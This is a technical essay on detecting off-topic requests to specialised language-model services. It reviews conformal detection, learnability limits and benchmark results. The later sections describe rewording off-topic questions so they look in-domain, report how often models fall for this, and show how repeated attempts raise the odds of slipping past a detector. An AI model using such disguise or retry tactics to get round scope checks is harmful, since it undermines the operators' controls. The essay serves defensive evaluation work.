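A conformal detector may accept nearly all off-topic requests, so any guarantee that it detects them requires an assumption about what they look like.

Overlap between the in-domain and out-of-domain distributions limits even the best possible detector. Its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs. If that distance is 0.1, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 15% of out-of-domain inputs.

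Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved a related result about learning. Their detector h learns only from in-domain examples, and its total error is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

R_in is the detector's error rate on in-domain inputs, R_out is the share of out-of-domain inputs it misses, and α is the unknown share of all inputs that are out-of-domain. Detection is called learnable if, with enough examples, the detector's overall error approaches the lowest that any available detector could achieve, whatever α is.

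When in-domain and off-topic requests overlap, a learner can't find the best detector from in-domain examples alone. An eye patient and a heart patient might both type "Can I stop taking the tablets?" Suppose such shared texts make up 10% of in-domain requests and 10% of off-topic ones, everything else is easy to separate, and a fraction α of all requests is off-topic. Accepting the shared texts gives an error of 0.1α and flagging them gives 0.1(1 − α), so the best detector accepts them when α is below one half and flags them when it is above. The learner can't determine which case applies, because in-domain examples contain no information about α, however many there are.

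Conformal calibration avoids this choice by fixing the false-alarm rate α in advance, but it does not guarantee any detection rate. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on α.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the in-domain and out-of-domain distributions do not overlap, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps that could belong to either distribution. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of texts of limited length is finite, so this theorem does not strictly rule out a detector for language models, but there are far more possible 100-token questions than anyone could collect. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution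 (OOD) Detection* (2025) also finds that detection without overlap can be unlearnable even under a weaker definition of learning.

These theorems rule out a universal detector, but useful detectors are still possible. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the in-domain ones in both label and style. This is consistent with the nearly perfect far-domain results for text.

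Trying to cover every alternative also has a cost, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose in-domain vectors consist of independent normal numbers with variance 1, and out-of-domain vectors differ only by a shift of 2 in one of those numbers. At ε = 0.05:

| What the detector uses | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The shifted number, with the direction of the shift known | 64% |
| The shifted number, with the direction unknown | 52% |
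| Mahalanobis distance over 100 numbers | 9% |
| Mahalanobis distance over 4,096 numbers | 5.5% |

With 4,096 numbers, random variation in the unshifted ones hides the shift almost completely. Real off-topic questions usually differ in many directions, and often by a larger amount, so real detectors can do much better. But a near-domain question may differ from in-domain ones in only a few directions, and the operator rarely knows which ones.

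### A change of subject or a change of style

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. A semantic shift affects features that help a model choose its label, as when a text belongs to an unseen class. A background shift affects other features, such as formality or genre. Whether a change is semantic or background depends on the task. For a model that judges whether a review is positive, moving from films to books is a background shift, because "best" means the same in both. For an eye clinic's assistant, a change in the subject of the questions is a semantic shift.

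They compared two scores. One was the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier in its chosen label, where low confidence suggests unfamiliar input. The other was perplexity under a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the in-domain texts:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is high when the T tokens are hard to predict. It depends on every token, so style and vocabulary affect it strongly. If background features are independent of the label, they do not affect an ideal classifier's confidence.

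The table shows AUROCs for some of the tests and, where measured, the change in the classifier's accuracy. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to judge whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other.

| In-domain | Out-of-domain | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |
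| Film-review sentences | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 points |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 0.757 | 0.561 | −4.4 points |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |

Perplexity did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts, but confidence did better on both semantic shifts. The semantic result is less certain because it comes from only two tests.

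Both scores did badly when the change was small. In one test, where people had made minimal edits to film reviews to reverse their sentiment, the AUROC was 0.535 for perplexity and 0.637 for confidence. Perplexity also failed on repetitive text, which is easy to predict. On one such set its AUROC was 0.196, meaning the altered texts usually scored as more typical than the originals.

Whether hidden-state scores respond more to style or to subject depends on the model. Mahalanobis distance on unmodified RoBERTa behaves like perplexity and responds mainly to style, while fine-tuning on class labels makes it more sensitive to subject. In *SCOPE*, Mahalanobis distance reacted far more to rewording than to a change of intent. An eye clinic needs a score that reacts more to intent than to wording.

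An operator should therefore test changes in style and changes in topic separately. In-domain questions in an unfamiliar style show whether the detector wrongly flags new wording, and off-topic questions in the usual style show whether it flags a change of subject. If a benchmark changes both at once, its results don't show which change triggered the detector.

### The "wrong questions" objection

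Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors are flawed in principle. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those in the training data, but the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. An input from a different distribution can have features close to the training data, or the reverse.

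In the clearest example, an image classifier learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It was then shown dogs. The classifier had never needed features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

Even when the model has useful features, irrelevant ones can mask them, as in the calculation with 4,096 numbers. On four image models, Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the in-domain images from a particular outlier set. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one outlier set could worsen detection on another, so a developer without out-of-domain examples can't choose them reliably.

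They also show that a better model of in-domain data can be a worse detector. Suppose in-domain values have mean 0 and out-of-domain values have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate in-domain model is centred on 0 and gives higher novelty scores to values farther from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the in-domain data poorly, but it gives higher scores to larger values and reaches 0.92. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio of the out-of-domain density to the in-domain density, and in-domain data provide information only about the second.

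Training on labelled outliers helps only if they resemble the outliers that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as labelled outliers. It then flagged bottles and cans as outliers but missed hamsters and mice. Probes trained on one set of off-topic questions can fail on another for the same reason.

Only part of this applies to specialised language models. The cat-and-dog problem arises because the classifier learned only from in-domain classes. A specialised model starts from a base model trained on text about almost everything, so its hidden states can differ between kidney and eye questions even if fine-tuning never required that distinction. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection, though their largest image model still made errors. They call part of that error irreducible because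 a classifier trained on labelled features from both in-domain and out-of-domain inputs could not remove it. But that classifier was linear, so a non-linear detector might do better.

Their language example is also less damaging than it looks. They fine-tuned BART, an older language model, on MNLI and tested detectors based on its uncertainty. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain examples, the detectors accepted more than 95% of SNLI examples and 92% of examples from QNLI, a question-answering dataset. Accepting the QNLI examples is a failure because the task is different. But SNLI has the same task and labels as MNLI. Arora and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI, and a service that can handle such inputs has little reason to reject them.

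A related objection, which Li and colleagues do not make in this form, is that a model can still be right about an unusual input. Perplexity separated Yelp reviews from film-review sentences almost perfectly, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews. Liu and colleagues adapted two out-of-domain scores to detect wrong answers, but these do not show that unfamiliarity predicts error, because both mainly measure how firmly the model favours its next token. When one of them also used the average hidden state from the task's own training data, its AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628, about the same as perplexity's.

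The best reply to both objections is to claim less for the detector. A small conformal p-value shows that a question is unusual for the service, not that the answer is probably wrong. This is still useful to an operator whose service has a defined scope. For example, a mathematics tutor may have reason to decline a question about nuclear power even if it could answer correctly. An operator who mainly wants to prevent wrong answers should compare the error rates on flagged and accepted requests. If the rates are similar, the detector isn't helping to prevent wrong answers, even if its AUROC is high.

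This reply does not solve the problem of near-domain detection, because the detector may still accept the kidney question even if the calibration is perfect and the p-value is interpreted correctly.

### Off-topic questions made to look in-domain

Near-domain questions resemble in-domain ones by accident, but users can disguise off-topic questions on purpose. Lei and colleagues also tested disguised questions in *OffTopicEval*, using 21 purpose-specific assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. They tested the 20 open-weight models and a few closed ones. The off-topic set had 3,351 plain exam questions and, for each assistant, a version of every question reworded to look in-domain but keep the same answer. In their checks, about 99% of the reworded questions kept the original content.

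The table gives results in English for some of the models.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
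| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The paper's introduction gives average miss rates of 12% for plain questions and 71% for disguised ones, but these averages cover only Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B). The 71% figure also appears to be a mistake. In the detailed results, the three models missed 83% of the disguised questions, and their refusal rate fell by 71 percentage points. Across the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, two from each of six families, the average miss rates were 30% for plain questions and 74% for disguised ones.

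Most of the open models therefore failed on disguised questions, but the results for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that this failure isn't inevitable. Lei and colleagues also conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more vulnerable. That held for some versions of Qwen-3, but the 30B version refused 93% of disguised questions with reasoning and 24% without it.

Once a model has answered one disguised question, it can become less likely to refuse later off-topic questions in the same conversation. In a test with the human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 (70B) normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 69% of disguised ones. After it had answered one disguised question, it refused 53% of plain questions and 3% of disguised ones. Across all 21 assistants, this model's average refusal rate for disguised questions was only 4%, compared with the initial 69% here,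 so vulnerability may depend heavily on the assistant's job or instructions.

Adding a short reminder of the instructions after each user message often helped models refuse disguised questions. With Llama-3.3 (70B), the refusal rate for these questions rose from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of suitable questions. With Gemma-3 (27B), the refusal rate rose from 18% to 69%, but acceptance of suitable questions fell from 74% to 37%.

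These assistants were general models specialised by instructions rather than fine-tuning, and the test measured whether they refused the questions. It didn't measure whether a detector could have recognised the questions from the models' activations. The miss rates therefore can't be used to estimate those of a conformal detector on MentaLLaMA or EYE-LLaMA.

A newer test suggests that recognising off-topic requests can be hard even without deliberate disguise. *Fence* (2026) describes small filters trained on synthetic examples generated from real user queries. On a test with 154 acceptable queries and 46 off-topic ones, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 72%, below the 77% that a filter would get by accepting everything. Its macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.45, which together with the accuracy implies that it caught only about two of the off-topic queries. The trained filter,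 with 1 billion weights, had a macro F1 of 0.66 and an accuracy of 76%, which implies that it caught nearly half of the off-topic queries but also flagged about 15% of the acceptable ones. The test is small and covers one service, so it is weak evidence about current models in general.

### Would hidden states reveal a disguised request?

No one appears to have published a test of a conformal hidden-state detector on disguised off-topic requests. Shaheen and Mendelson tested only ordinary dataset splits, and the paraphrases in *SCOPE* were in-domain questions that a detector should accept. In the nearest result, PRISM-BC succeeded on mathematics problems rewritten as medical stories, but that filter was trained on labelled off-topic answers.

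*OffTopicEval* provides two pieces of indirect evidence about detecting disguised questions. In a two-dimensional plot for the medical scheduler, the centre of the off-topic questions moved towards the in-domain questions after rewording. This would make distance scores less effective, although plots of this kind distort distances. Lei and colleagues also added a vector to the hidden states of three small models to make them follow their instructions. For a banking assistant on Qwen-3 (4B), this raised refusals of disguised questions from 24% to 45%. The gain suggests that hidden states can influence whether the model stays within its scope, but it doesn't show that a detector could use them to identify disguised questions.

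To answer a disguised question about kidneys, the model has to identify the real subject, so some layer probably represents it. A probe trained on suitable examples might detect that representation. Mahalanobis distance is less promising because it also depends on thousands of other directions, and the disguise makes the question look in-domain in many of them.

Repeated attempts make a missed detection more likely. If a detector catches 64% of disguised requests and the attempts are independent, a user who tries five times has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Even at 95% detection, the chance is 23%.

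The *OffTopicEval* questions could support a direct test, but each assistant has only 50 in-domain questions per language. That is enough for a detector to flag requests at ε = 0.05, but too few to calibrate it precisely and still measure false alarms. The test would also need in-domain questions reworded in the same way. Without them, a detector could score well by recognising the style of the rewording, and would then reject legitimate users who write that way.
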